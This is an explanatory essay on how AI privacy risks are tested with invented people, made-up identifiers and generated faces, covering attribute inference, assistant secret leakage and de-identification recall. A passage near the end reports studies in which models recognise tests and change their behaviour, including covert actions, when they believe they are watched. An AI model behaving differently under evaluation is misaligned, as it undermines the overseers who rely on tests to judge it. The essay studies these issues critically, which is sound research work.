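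Differences between how invented and real people write would matter most where the attacker is a program trained on other people in the same dataset. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes one such attack. Some language models keep a running internal summary of the text they have read, and the attacker in this study had access to a small part of that summary but none of the text. A predictor trained on some of the invented people in SynthPAI estimated the others' ages with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. The experiment shows that the summary contains information about the writer. The attack's accuracy on real people would depend on whether they write the way people their age are expected to.

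The labels can also be incomplete. Of the 4,730 tags in the final data, 4,072 began as GPT-4's suggestions. If GPT-4 and the human reviewer both missed a clue, the fact it points to is not in the answer key, and a better model gets no credit for inferring it.

### Newer models, same invented people

Du and colleagues found that, with the original prompt, GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4 on SynthPAI, with gains ranging from 0.4 percentage points for sex to 4.5 for location. Changing the method to AutoProfiler made more difference, raising accuracy on occupation from 73.9% to 95.4% for GPT-4 and from 78.2% to 97.5% for GPT-5. A developer who had tested only with the original prompt would have badly underestimated what GPT-4 could do.

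Scores this high make it hard to tell strong models apart. They may also not all reflect inference. SynthPAI has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it and may have partly memorized the answers. Du and colleagues raise a similar concern about GPT-5 and their Twitter data. Testers can avoid this problem by generating new people with the same software, but Yukhymenko and colleagues' comparison with real users did not include those new people.

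Researchers still use the original 300, partly for lack of alternatives. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses them to test defences against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) used SynthPAI comments to study messages to chatbots. It asked 240 Americans to guess what a model could infer from short texts, then to rewrite the texts to prevent those inferences. Participants guessed only slightly better than chance, and their rewrites prevented the inference 28% of the time.

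Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the texts look odd as chatbot messages, since they began as forum comments. They used these texts because existing collections of chatbot conversations don't include the true facts about the users. The participants were also editing a stranger's words. People may be better at spotting clues about themselves because they know their own lives, or worse because those details seem too ordinary to notice.

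### Invented accounts modelled on real ones

SynthPAI's people exist only in text, but social media accounts also reveal personal information through photographs, screenshots and the times of posts. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) created SopriBench, a set of 50 invented accounts with 500 posts and 1,569 images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a hidden profile of 28 attributes for each person and planned which attributes the posts would expose. It split most of the exposed facts across several posts. For example, a commuter station in one post, a café in another and a delivery screenshot in a third might together point to a home address. Seven people then corrected the generated images.

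The scoring distinguishes a vague guess from a precise and damaging one. Each exposed fact *j* has a sensitivity *s* from 1 to 5, and each answer gets a score *g* from 0 to 1 for how specific and correct it is. The Privacy Exposure Score is

PES = Σ(g_j · s_j) / Σ s_j

Suppose an account exposes a home address with sensitivity 4 and a favourite food with sensitivity 1. If a system names the food exactly and earns half marks for naming only the city in the address, it scores (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5, or 0.6. If it gets the food right and the address wrong, it scores 0.2.

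The choice of score can change which system looks more dangerous. Peng and colleagues built an agent that guesses facts about an account's owner and checks the guesses against other posts, maps and web searches. The agent found 71% of the exposed facts at some level of detail and had a PES of 0.55. Without the checking step, it found 74%, but its PES fell to 0.50 because its answers were vaguer or were about less sensitive facts. A system that read only the text found 34%, so a text-only test would miss many of the facts exposed in these accounts.

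To make the invented accounts realistic, the team studied 318 real ones, 161 on the Chinese platform Rednote and 157 on Instagram, with 11,243 posts and 46,771 images. They found candidates by searching for tags such as "payslip", "visa", "cancer", "bipolar disorder" and "coming out", and left out public figures and professional content creators. Annotators read each account and recorded where clues appeared, what private facts the clues might expose and how several posts could be combined. The generator received these patterns but not the posts. The team did not release the real posts, images or usernames.

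This protects the 318 people from anyone who downloads the benchmark, but the annotators still had to profile them, looking for their private facts to describe how such facts leak. Many of the search tags concern health or sexual orientation, which are among the GDPR's special categories. SynthPAI drew on real people far less directly, using topics from communities that had proved revealing in the earlier study.

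With SopriBench, one group of researchers holds the sensitive material, and others can reuse the invented accounts without collecting more. That is better than every team profiling its own few hundred people. But outsiders can't inspect the private collection, so they have to trust that the group stored it safely, that the patterns contain nothing identifying and that the invented accounts resemble the real ones.

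In their main comparison of systems, Peng and colleagues use only invented accounts, so it offers no evidence on whether the systems would rank the same way or score at similar levels with real users. They say that they designed the benchmark for controlled tests, not to estimate how common leaks are. The exposure rate is largely a design choice, since they decided that 63% of the exposed facts would require combining posts.

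The paper's reader study is also less reassuring than it seems, because the 104 participants could tell real images from generated ones, though not reliably. They were correct 61% of the time when answers are counted simply as right or wrong. The paper instead reports a "weighted accuracy" of 0.44 and describes this as near chance. But a correct answer of "probably" earned only half a point, so someone choosing at random among the four answers would average 0.375, not 0.5.

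### Assistants with invented mailboxes

An assistant that answers messages for its user has to know private facts and decide whom to tell. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses four invented communities with 48 people and nearly 32,000 documents, including private chats, group conversations, blog posts, purchase histories and conversations with an AI assistant. Relationships have start and end dates, so someone stops being an employee's manager when the employee changes jobs. Each secret comes with a list of the people who may know it, so telling anyone else clearly counts as a leak.

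In one example, a user is planning a surprise 1980s party for a partner called Alex. Another language model plays an acquaintance who is not supposed to know. It either asks about the party directly or steers the conversation towards it, perhaps by asking for 1980s music recommendations. The assistant searches the user's documents for relevant material before each reply and answers in the user's style. The conversation ends after ten rounds or once the assistant reveals the secret. Three other models vote on whether a leak occurred, and only a complete disclosure counts. A human reviewer agreed with the models' verdict in 93 of 100 sampled conversations.

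The team ran the test with an ordinary prompt and again with one that told the assistant to protect secrets. The table shows the share of conversations that ended in a leak:

| Model | Direct questions, ordinary prompt | Direct questions, privacy prompt | Indirect questions, ordinary prompt | Indirect questions, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 0.5% |
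| Qwen3 30B | 19.3% | 6.8% | 17.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6% | 10.1% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 18.1% | 14.2% | 11.7% |

The paper's summary reports that assistants leaked secrets in up to 26.56% of interactions and that the privacy prompt lowered this to 5.12%. The first figure is the worst result for any model, while the second is an average over all of them. The average without the prompt is 15.80%, so the prompt cut leakage by about two-thirds, not the four-fifths that the summary's figures imply. The 5.12% may also be slightly low, because the five rates for direct questions with the prompt have a simple average of 7.4%, but the paper gives 5.43% without explaining the difference. Kimi K2 leaked more secrets to direct questions with the prompt than without it.

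An assistant that kept everything secret would be useless, so the team also measured how often it withheld a secret from someone entitled to know it. On average, this fell from 36% to 28% with the privacy prompt. With either prompt, the document search fetched a document containing the secret in about 62% of the turns in which the person asking had no right to it, so any protection came from the model not using what it had just read.

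That weakness probably exists in real mailboxes too, because ranking documents by relevance doesn't depend on who is asking. The leakage rates are less likely to apply to real users. Most acquaintances don't spend ten rounds trying to extract a secret, which suggests the test exaggerates the risk in ordinary conversation. But the test counts only complete disclosures, so it misses hints that would reveal the secret to someone who knows the user well.

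The secrets may also be unusually easy to recognise. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues designed each one to be unmistakably sensitive to an outsider, and their examples include fraud and the theft of intellectual property. In a separate check, they gave the five models 161 snippets that contained a secret. Four models recognised every one, and Qwen3 30B missed one. The team concludes that the models can recognise sensitive information but fail to protect it. Real mailboxes, however, contain many borderline items, such as a calendar entry for a clinic or a message about a friend's debts. A prompt that tells the assistant to guard secrets might work less well when it isn't obvious what counts as a secret.

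The paper reports no test on real users' data. The team checked realism in one invented community of eight people by comparing their profiles, conversations and secrets with each other. For instance, they found that 60 of the 71 planned secrets appeared word for word and the other 11 in different words. This confirms that the generator followed its instructions, but it doesn't show whether real correspondence would produce similar leaks.

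Mukhopadhyay and colleagues defend invented data as an ethical necessity. They argue that publishing real secrets so that others could repeat the test would itself violate privacy, and that in real life it is often unclear who is allowed to know what. The first point is a good reason not to publish anyone's mailbox, but researchers could still run the same assistants on the mailboxes of people who agree to it and publish only the leakage rates. The second point is also a reason to test on real data, because an assistant in use will have to handle the unclear cases. Developers can use PrivacyBench to compare models and prompts under fixed conditions, but without a matching test on real correspondence, they can't tell whether an average leakage rate of 5% overestimates or underestimates the rate for actual users.

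## Made-up names and identifiers

Testers who have real documents can keep the text and replace only the details that identify someone. In a hospital letter, for example, they leave the abbreviations, typing errors and medical content unchanged, but replace the patient's name, address and record number with made-up ones, called surrogate identifiers.

Most research on these surrogates concerns detectors, programs that find identifying details in text so that a hospital or company can remove them. Any name a detector misses is leaked, so the most important score is recall, the share of identifying details the detector finds. If recall on made-up details predicts recall on real ones, surrogates are useful for testing.

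### Where the fake details come from

Faker, a library that testers use to invent people, stores lists of names and address parts for many countries and combines them at random. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) used the open model Llama 3 70B to write 8,688 medical and legal enquiries with placeholders for the enquirer's personal details, then used Faker to fill them in. One of the sample people is Lucy Cechtelar of 426 Jordy Lodge, Cartwrightshire, South Carolina 88120. The town doesn't exist, and the postcode belongs to New Mexico.

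Reserved identifiers, which can't belong to anyone, are even less realistic. They include email addresses at example.com, North American phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 and US social security numbers that begin with 000. A detector could find every email address in such a test by searching for "example.com" and then miss real addresses. The study of models for computer security teams suggested that reserved identifiers may also leak less than realistic ones when testers plant them in training data.

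Detectors can also learn to recognise the source of a detail instead of whether it is personal. Savkin and colleagues wanted detectors to flag the writer's own details and ignore public ones, such as a company's website. They generated the personal details with Faker and the public ones with Llama. A detector they trained on the medical texts found 93% of the personal names in the legal texts, and 87% of the names it flagged were correct. It may have learned to recognise personal information, or only to tell Faker's names from Llama's. Testing it on the legal texts doesn't show which, because their details come from the same two sources as those in the medical texts.

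Replacing details in real records avoids some of these problems. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes, replaces names with believable ones of the same form. It encrypts record numbers while preserving their length and pattern, and it shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so the intervals between events stay correct.

Shifted dates still carry information about the real ones. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, found that staff had written 91% of the 4,770 hospital notes in their study between Monday and Friday. If a patient had appointments on all five weekdays and never at a weekend, only about one shift in seven would put all the dates back on weekdays, so an attacker could narrow 88 possible shifts to 12 or 13. Hellemans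 and colleagues recommend shifts of more than a year where feasible.

### Training and testing on real and surrogate records

The classic experiment on surrogates is *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification* (Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2010). The researchers used records of over 500 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, including laboratory reports, medication orders and discharge summaries. They made a second version of the records with surrogate identifiers, then trained and tested a detector on every combination of the two versions. The table gives the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

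| | Tested on real identifiers | Tested on surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real identifiers | 0.960 | 0.862 |
| Trained on surrogates | 0.728 | 0.980 |

Testing on surrogates can make a detector look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it was trained on surrogates or real records. A hospital that used surrogates for both training and testing would have measured 0.980, then got 0.728 on its actual patients' records. A hospital that trained on real records and tested on surrogates would have underestimated its detector.

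Yeniterzi and colleagues attribute the damage to the replacement identifiers being more regular, and so less realistic, than the originals. Overall accuracy didn't reflect most of it. Accuracy was still 0.942 in the worst case because most words in a medical record don't identify anyone.

These numbers describe one early statistical detector, and modern ones learn from far more text. Hellemans and colleagues' study is the closest recent equivalent. They trained one compact language model on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital and another, with the same design, on artificial Dutch notes. GPT-5.4 mini wrote most of the artificial notes around made-up patients. The team tested both models, along with existing tools, on 300 real hospital notes and 300 artificial ones, and measured the share of identifying characters that each found:

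| Detector | Real hospital notes | Artificial notes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hospital notes | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Trained on artificial notes | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| deidentify, an earlier Dutch tool | 86.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model | 84.2% | 90.9% |

The first two rows repeat the pattern from 2010 with smaller gaps, but small differences in recall matter. The model trained on artificial notes missed 0.2% of the identifying characters in similar artificial notes and 3.9% in real ones, about 20 times the rate.

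The artificial and real notes also produced different rankings. Qwen3-8B scored 14 points higher than deidentify on the artificial notes but did slightly worse on the hospital's real notes, so a hospital choosing between the two by the artificial test would have picked the wrong one.

However, results on real notes from one place didn't predict how the models would rank elsewhere either. On 100 notes from a Belgian general practice, the model trained on artificial text found 90.3% of the identifying characters and the hospital-trained model found 87.0%. Hellemans and colleagues argue that a model trained on a single hospital's notes learns that hospital's habits, and that training on deliberately varied artificial notes reduces this problem. One physician labelled both the general practice notes and the artificial ones, so some differences between the test sets may come from the labelling.

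Because the whole text was artificial, the table can't show how much the identifiers alone contributed. To measure that, the team changed one feature at a time in 100 notes from each test set. Using different names caused no statistically significant loss of recall. Changing the format of patients' names lowered the hospital-trained model's recall by up to 19.2 points, while no change lowered the other model's recall by more than 4.6 points. Each comparison used between 19 and 98 notes, so these figures are rough. Still, a tester who replaces "DE SMET, J." with "Emma Peeters" may distort the result more by changing the format than by changing the name.

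Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, ran a larger test of replacement alone. They used a commercial tool to replace 5,273 details in seven collections of text and checked whether 11 detectors, nine of them language models, found the new values as often as the old ones. Average recall fell only from 75.9% to 74.7%. For three of the detectors, the team also measured recall with Faker's values on part of the data:

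| Detector | Original details | Commercial surrogates | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 75.9% | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| OBI RoBERTa | 72.4% | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 78.4% | 78.5% | 82.4% |

Faker's details were the easiest to find in every case. Bao and colleagues attribute this to Faker's details being more typical than real ones. But nearly all the "original" details in these collections were also artificial, so the study mostly compares different kinds of made-up data. The researchers also work for the company that developed the commercial tool, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested it on real patient records.

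The average changes are small, but the changes for individual details are larger. In 335 cases, one of these three detectors found the original detail but missed the commercial surrogate. When the team put a Faker value in the same place, the detector found it 71% of the time. Whether a detector misses a particular person's details may therefore depend heavily on which values the tester happens to draw.

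Automatic replacement also favours details that are easy to detect. The detectors found 75.9% of the details that the commercial tool had replaced, but only 59.3% of those it had left alone. For dates, the figures were 83.5% and 43.0%. A test that counts only replaced details will therefore make detectors look better than they are. In a collection of Spanish case reports, the tool replaced only 52% of the labelled details. If those reports had contained real identifiers, the other 48% would have remained in test data that was meant to be safe, so someone would have had to read every document before the data was used.

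### Names that look like something else

Fake-data libraries mostly supply names that are easy to recognise as names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested language models on less obvious names. Their benchmark, AmBench, contains about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, medical syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For comparison, they used 200 of the most popular American first names of the past century.

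GPT-4o helped write two-sentence texts in which either a person or a thing would make sense. One of the paper's examples describes finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site and says that the culprit probably left after a few days. Adomite is a real surname, but it resembles the mineral adamite, and "traces of" suggests a substance. The team placed each name in five such texts and asked 12 language models and two conventional tools to list the personal details. The table shows recall for a selection of them:

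| Detector | Popular names | Place-like | Organisation-like | Mineral-like | All ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 98% | 65% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 97% | 68% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 87% | 59% | 12% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 85% | 67% | 10% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 95% | 76% | 60% | 87% |
| PrivateAI (commercial tool) | 99.5% | 99% | 65% | 18% | 72% |
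| Flair (conventional tagger) | 96.5% | 93% | 83% | 41% | 83% |

Pham and colleagues summarise the loss as 20–40%, but the range between models is wider. Across all the ambiguous names, GPT-5-mini lost about 14 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 37. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing, mainly because it had also missed many popular names.

The tools' ranking also changed. Llama came last on popular names and first on ambiguous ones, although it flagged far more things that weren't names. PrivateAI beat Flair by 3 points on popular names but lost to it by 11 on ambiguous ones. A tester who filled documents with popular names would have chosen the worse tool for people with unusual names.

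The researchers call the cause name regularity bias. A model classifies a word partly by its spelling and the words that usually appear near it, even when the sentence allows another reading. The models often labelled organisation-like names as organisations, and a system that also removes organisations would still delete names labelled this way. They often left mineral-like names off the list altogether, so no later step could have protected those people.

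Rarity explains only part of this. For names resembling organisations or bacteria, recall generally rose with the number of Google results for the name. For names resembling minerals, most models' recall rose slightly, then fell for the most common names. Pham and colleagues also tried more than 4,000 real Reddit usernames that look like ordinary hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog". GPT-5-mini found 37% of them, compared with 87% of the usernames of very active accounts.

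AmBench is deliberately difficult, and some of its texts may have no clear answer. In a survey of 204 people, which concentrated on names that models often get wrong, participants recognised 66% of the ambiguous names as people but also classed 40% of the things in the control questions as people. Pham and colleagues argue that people would at least notice that an unfamiliar word was a name of some kind, whereas models sometimes overlooked it completely.

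In an addendum, the team reports that newer models do much better, with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash finding 92–93% of the ambiguous names without false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved when the prompt warned about unusual names and included an example, with recall rising from 78% to 95%. But a developer would have to know about the weakness to write that warning, and a test with popular names would not have revealed it.

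Even a test with a realistic mix of names can hide the problem if only average recall is reported. Suppose an archive mentions 100,000 people, 5% of whom have ambiguous names, and a detector performs as GPT-5 did. It would miss 2,470 of the 95,000 people with ordinary names and 1,400 of the other 5,000. Its overall recall would be 96.1%, little more than a point below its score on popular names, yet people with ambiguous names would make up 36% of those exposed. Most real sentences are less ambiguous than AmBench's, so the actual gap would probably be smaller. Testers can see the gap only if they report recall separately for different kinds of names.

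Names also differ in how language models split them into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. "Emily" can be one token while "Emilee" becomes two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 models. Only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12. Among the more common names, 47.2% of those associated with white voters were a single token in at least one model, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black voters. Differences remained after the researchers allowed for each name's length and frequency.

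They then compared pairs of names matched for these and other properties, and found that single-token names and split names led to different internal associations in tasks such as hiring and lending. They did not test whether models detect or leak one kind more often. But their results are a reason for caution when a tester swaps "Emilee" for "Emily", because the swap also changes the number of tokens. In a memorisation test, the model would have to reproduce several tokens for one name and only one for the other.

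### Whether models notice that the details are fake

Fabricated details might also change how a model behaves. An assistant might treat an address at example.com as harmless to share and give it out freely, so the test would overstate leakage. If it instead treated the address as a sign of a test, it might take extra care, and the test would understate leakage. Faker can leave other clues, such as an age that contradicts the rest of a medical record. In Bao and colleagues' tests, Faker's random ages cut three models' accuracy at identifying a patient's age group by 14 to 23 points.

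There is little direct evidence on whether such clues affect privacy tests. An experiment would have to keep the conversation and the secret the same, change only how realistic the details look, and compare the leakage rates. Recent privacy benchmarks vary other things. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) runs an agent on PrivacyLens, an existing test that supplies all the background and checks a single action. After the researchers rechecked the apparent failures and found that some were errors in the test itself, about 90% of the actions showed no detected violation. They argue that such tests are a useful basic check but miss leaks that occur when an agent gathers information in one task and passes it on in another, a limitation that concerns the structure of the task rather than fake names.

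*AgentCIScope* (2026) has 936 tasks built from public and synthetic material. It found that task length alone did not increase leakage much. It acknowledges that its scenarios can't capture all the ambiguity and personal expectations of real interactions, but it doesn't measure how much this changes the results.

There is much more evidence that models can recognise tests in general. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Dataconomy's *Can AI tell when it's being tested?* (2025), a report on an earlier study, lists synthetic or unrealistic prompts among the clues models mentioned. Made-up details could plausibly be such a clue, but neither source isolates their effect.

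Models that appear to recognize a test may sometimes be responding to its layout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such classifiers respond mainly to the structured formats common in benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. An invented email thread has no multiple-choice format, so results from ordinary benchmarks may not apply to it.

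Li and colleagues measure whether models recognise a test, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed findings on the latter. In one earlier study, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, on open models, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including some associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model's behaviour changed. Of these results, this is the most relevant to fabricated details, but the talk doesn't present the experiment as a privacy test.

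*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrites test prompts to look more like real use while keeping their meaning, then compares the model's answers to both versions. Testers could adapt this method for privacy tests by creating two versions of an invented mailbox. One could use example.com and Faker's default names, and the other could use less typical names and a domain the tester has registered. Addresses at that domain would look ordinary, and any message sent to them would reach only the tester.

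## Synthetic faces as test subjects

Testers can replace the name in a hospital letter and keep the rest, but in a portrait the face itself identifies the person. For tests on images, researchers therefore generate faces of people who don't exist.

Testers use synthetic faces in two different tests. In a verification test, a system compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Face search relies on this ability, because matching a stranger's photograph to a named one identifies the stranger. In a naming test, the tester shows a chatbot one picture and asks who the person is, where they live or what they do. The tester can score verification knowing only which pictures show the same person, but scoring naming requires the person's name, which a generated face doesn't have.

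### A face without a name

Suppose a tester shows 1,000 generated faces to two chatbots. One refuses to identify any of them, and the other names somebody for 50 of the faces. All 50 are false identifications, so the test has found a real fault in the second chatbot.

A chatbot that names only the people it recognises would name nobody in a test that uses synthetic faces. It would get the same perfect score as a chatbot that refuses to name anyone. Yet it is a much greater threat to privacy, because it might correctly name thousands of private individuals whose photographs were in its training data. In profiling tests, a tester can count how often a model guesses someone's religion or income from a generated face, but can't mark the guesses right or wrong because the person doesn't exist.

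As with canaries, the tester must plant the information that the test will look for. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, chose 400 generated faces and gave each a random name, address, phone number, health record and criminal history. GPT-4o turned these details into 20 question-and-answer pairs per face. The team then fine-tuned two vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, on all 8,000 pairs. Afterwards, another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers at 86 and 82 out of 100.

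The team also asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the questions about 100 of the faces before teaching it anything. Its answers matched 3.4% of the private details. This baseline serves the same purpose as the controls in a canary test.

The same study shows that a model can refuse to answer questions about people while still holding information about them. The team tried to make the models forget 20 of the 400 people, in one case by training them to give replies such as "I cannot answer that." After this training, the smaller model's answers contained 6.9% of the keywords about those people, fewer than the 13.3% from a model that had never learned about them. But its score on a membership inference test, which should be low if the information is gone, was 64.2, compared with 12.3 for the model that had never learned about them.

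Each person in this study had only one picture, so a model could succeed by remembering the picture rather than the face. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new pictures. Its dataset has seven scenarios, such as family, friends and property, with ten people in each and about 25 pictures per person. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the pictures, along with generated variants and revealing descriptions, and tested them on the rest. They report that LLaVA and two other models learned to recognise the people and infer who owned a car or a pet, and that training on synthetic images could also produce this result.

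Generated faces also avoid a problem with real ones. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for making models forget people, points out that a real face may already be in a model's training data, which would distort the measurement. For the same reason, planted faces can't reveal which real people a released chatbot already recognises, so testing that requires photographs of real people, such as volunteers who have agreed to it.

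### Making several pictures of one person

For verification, the tester needs at least two pictures of each invented person, and they should differ as ordinary photographs do. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, review 25 generated datasets, which use several methods:

- IDiff-Face uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture. It keeps the numbers that describe a face constant and changes the noise.
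- DCFace combines an invented identity with the style of another picture. Vec2Face makes small changes to the numbers that describe the face.
- MorphFace guides its generator with a three-dimensional face model, which helps to vary each person's appearance.
- SFace, SFace2 and IDNet train a generator on photographs labelled by person, then request more pictures for each label. Each invented person therefore starts from a real one.
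- DigiFace-1M builds 110,000 people from scans of 511 people who gave their consent, adding features such as hair and clothing. The results look unnatural.

If a synthetic person's pictures are too similar, every system passes the test. If they differ too much, they no longer show the same person, and the test scores a system as wrong for correctly classifying them as different people.

### How verification is scored

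A face recognition model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how similar two embeddings are on a scale from −1 to 1. Two pictures count as a match if their similarity is above a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the model matches, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it doesn't match. (FMR meant something else in the earlier formula for matching Reddit accounts.) A higher threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

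Suppose a test has 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs, and the tester sets the threshold so that 30 of the different-person pairs match, a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. If the system then rejects 120 of the same-person pairs, its false non-match rate (FNMR) is 4%. Researchers call this figure FMR100, because the threshold allows one false match in 100 different-person pairs. FMR1000 is the FNMR when the threshold allows one false match in 1,000, and ZeroFMR is the FNMR when it allows none. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal.

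With 3,000 different-person pairs, FMR1000 depends on about three of them and ZeroFMR on one, so a single odd picture can change either result considerably.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues' review tested one strong recognition model on a million pairs of each kind from each dataset. Five of the results show how much the datasets differ:

| Generated dataset | Average similarity, same person | Average similarity, different people | EER |
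|---|---|---|---|
| HyperFace | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| Vec2Face | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| MorphFace | 0.44 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| SynFace | 0.20 | 0.08 | 34.3% |
| ControlFace10k | 0.67 | 0.62 | 40.8% |

In ControlFace10k, pictures of different people look almost as similar as pictures of the same person. In SynFace, pictures of the same person vary so much that, according to the review, a human probably wouldn't accept them as the same person. The recognition model was the same throughout, so the high error rates come from the generated pictures.

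### Twelve generated datasets against seven real ones

In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether generated faces can replace real ones for comparing face recognition systems. They ran 24 models on 12 generated datasets and seven established benchmarks of real photographs. One of the real-photograph benchmarks, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), is now so easy that most recent systems score close to 100%. CPLFW and CALFW are versions of LFW with larger differences in pose or age. AgeDB-30 pairs pictures taken about 30 years apart, CFP-FP pairs frontal views with profiles, and IJB-B and IJB-C combine several pictures or video frames of each person.

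For each generated dataset, the team drew 3,000 pairs of each kind and checked whether the models ranked in the same order as on real faces. The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over the seven real benchmarks, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Generated dataset | EER | FMR100 | FMR1000 | ZeroFMR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
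| MorphFace | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Digi2Real | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| HyperFace | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| SynFace | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| IDiff-Face | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| SFace2 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
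| Langevin-DisCo | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| SynMulti-PIE | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.56 | −0.52 |

MorphFace and Vec2Face agree with the real benchmarks about as well as the real benchmarks agree with each other. On ZeroFMR, each real benchmark has an average correlation of 0.58 to 0.78 with the other six, and MorphFace's average is slightly higher than any of these. When the team ranked models by overall accuracy, both generated datasets had correlations above 0.85 with the real ones, slightly below the correlations among the real benchmarks.

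The paper gives conflicting FMR1000 figures for MorphFace and Vec2Face. The table above lists 0.88 and 0.90, which are at the lower edge of the real benchmarks' range of averages (0.89 to 0.97). A separate breakdown gives both 0.95, well inside that range.

SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k came last, although both were designed for testing and most of the others for training. The 2025 review had described SynMulti-PIE as the most promising of the generated benchmarks then available. A buyer who used ControlFace10k to choose a system would tend to pick a worse one.

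Greater statistical similarity to real photographs did not always make a dataset a better benchmark. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, CemiFace is closer to the real benchmarks than MorphFace or Vec2Face, but it ranks the models less well. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think that variety among pictures of the same person, combined with a clear separation between different people, matters most.

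The choice of statistic also affects how closely a synthetic test appears to match real ones. On EER, CemiFace has a linear correlation of 0.97 with the real benchmarks but a rank correlation of only 0.65. This can happen when a few models are much weaker than the others, because they produce a high linear correlation on any reasonable test, even one that puts the better models in the wrong order. Buyers mostly choose among those better models.

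The ranking on Vec2Face may also be distorted. Seven of the 24 models were trained only on generated faces, two of them on faces from Vec2Face, and those two may do unusually well when Vec2Face is the test. MorphFace's result is easier to trust because none of the models were trained on its faces.

### Agreement in rank and in level

Agreement on error rates is much weaker than agreement on order. The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's score on generated faces and its score on real ones:

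| Measure | MorphFace | Vec2Face |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| EER | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| FMR100 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| FMR1000 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| ZeroFMR | 23.8 | 23.8 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that both datasets can directly replace real ones for measuring accuracy and EER, and can be used for ranking on the other measures. The claim about accuracy and EER seems too strong. A system with 99% accuracy on real photographs and 96% on generated ones makes four times as many errors on the generated ones. For a good system, a three-point gap can be larger than the error rate the tester wants to measure.

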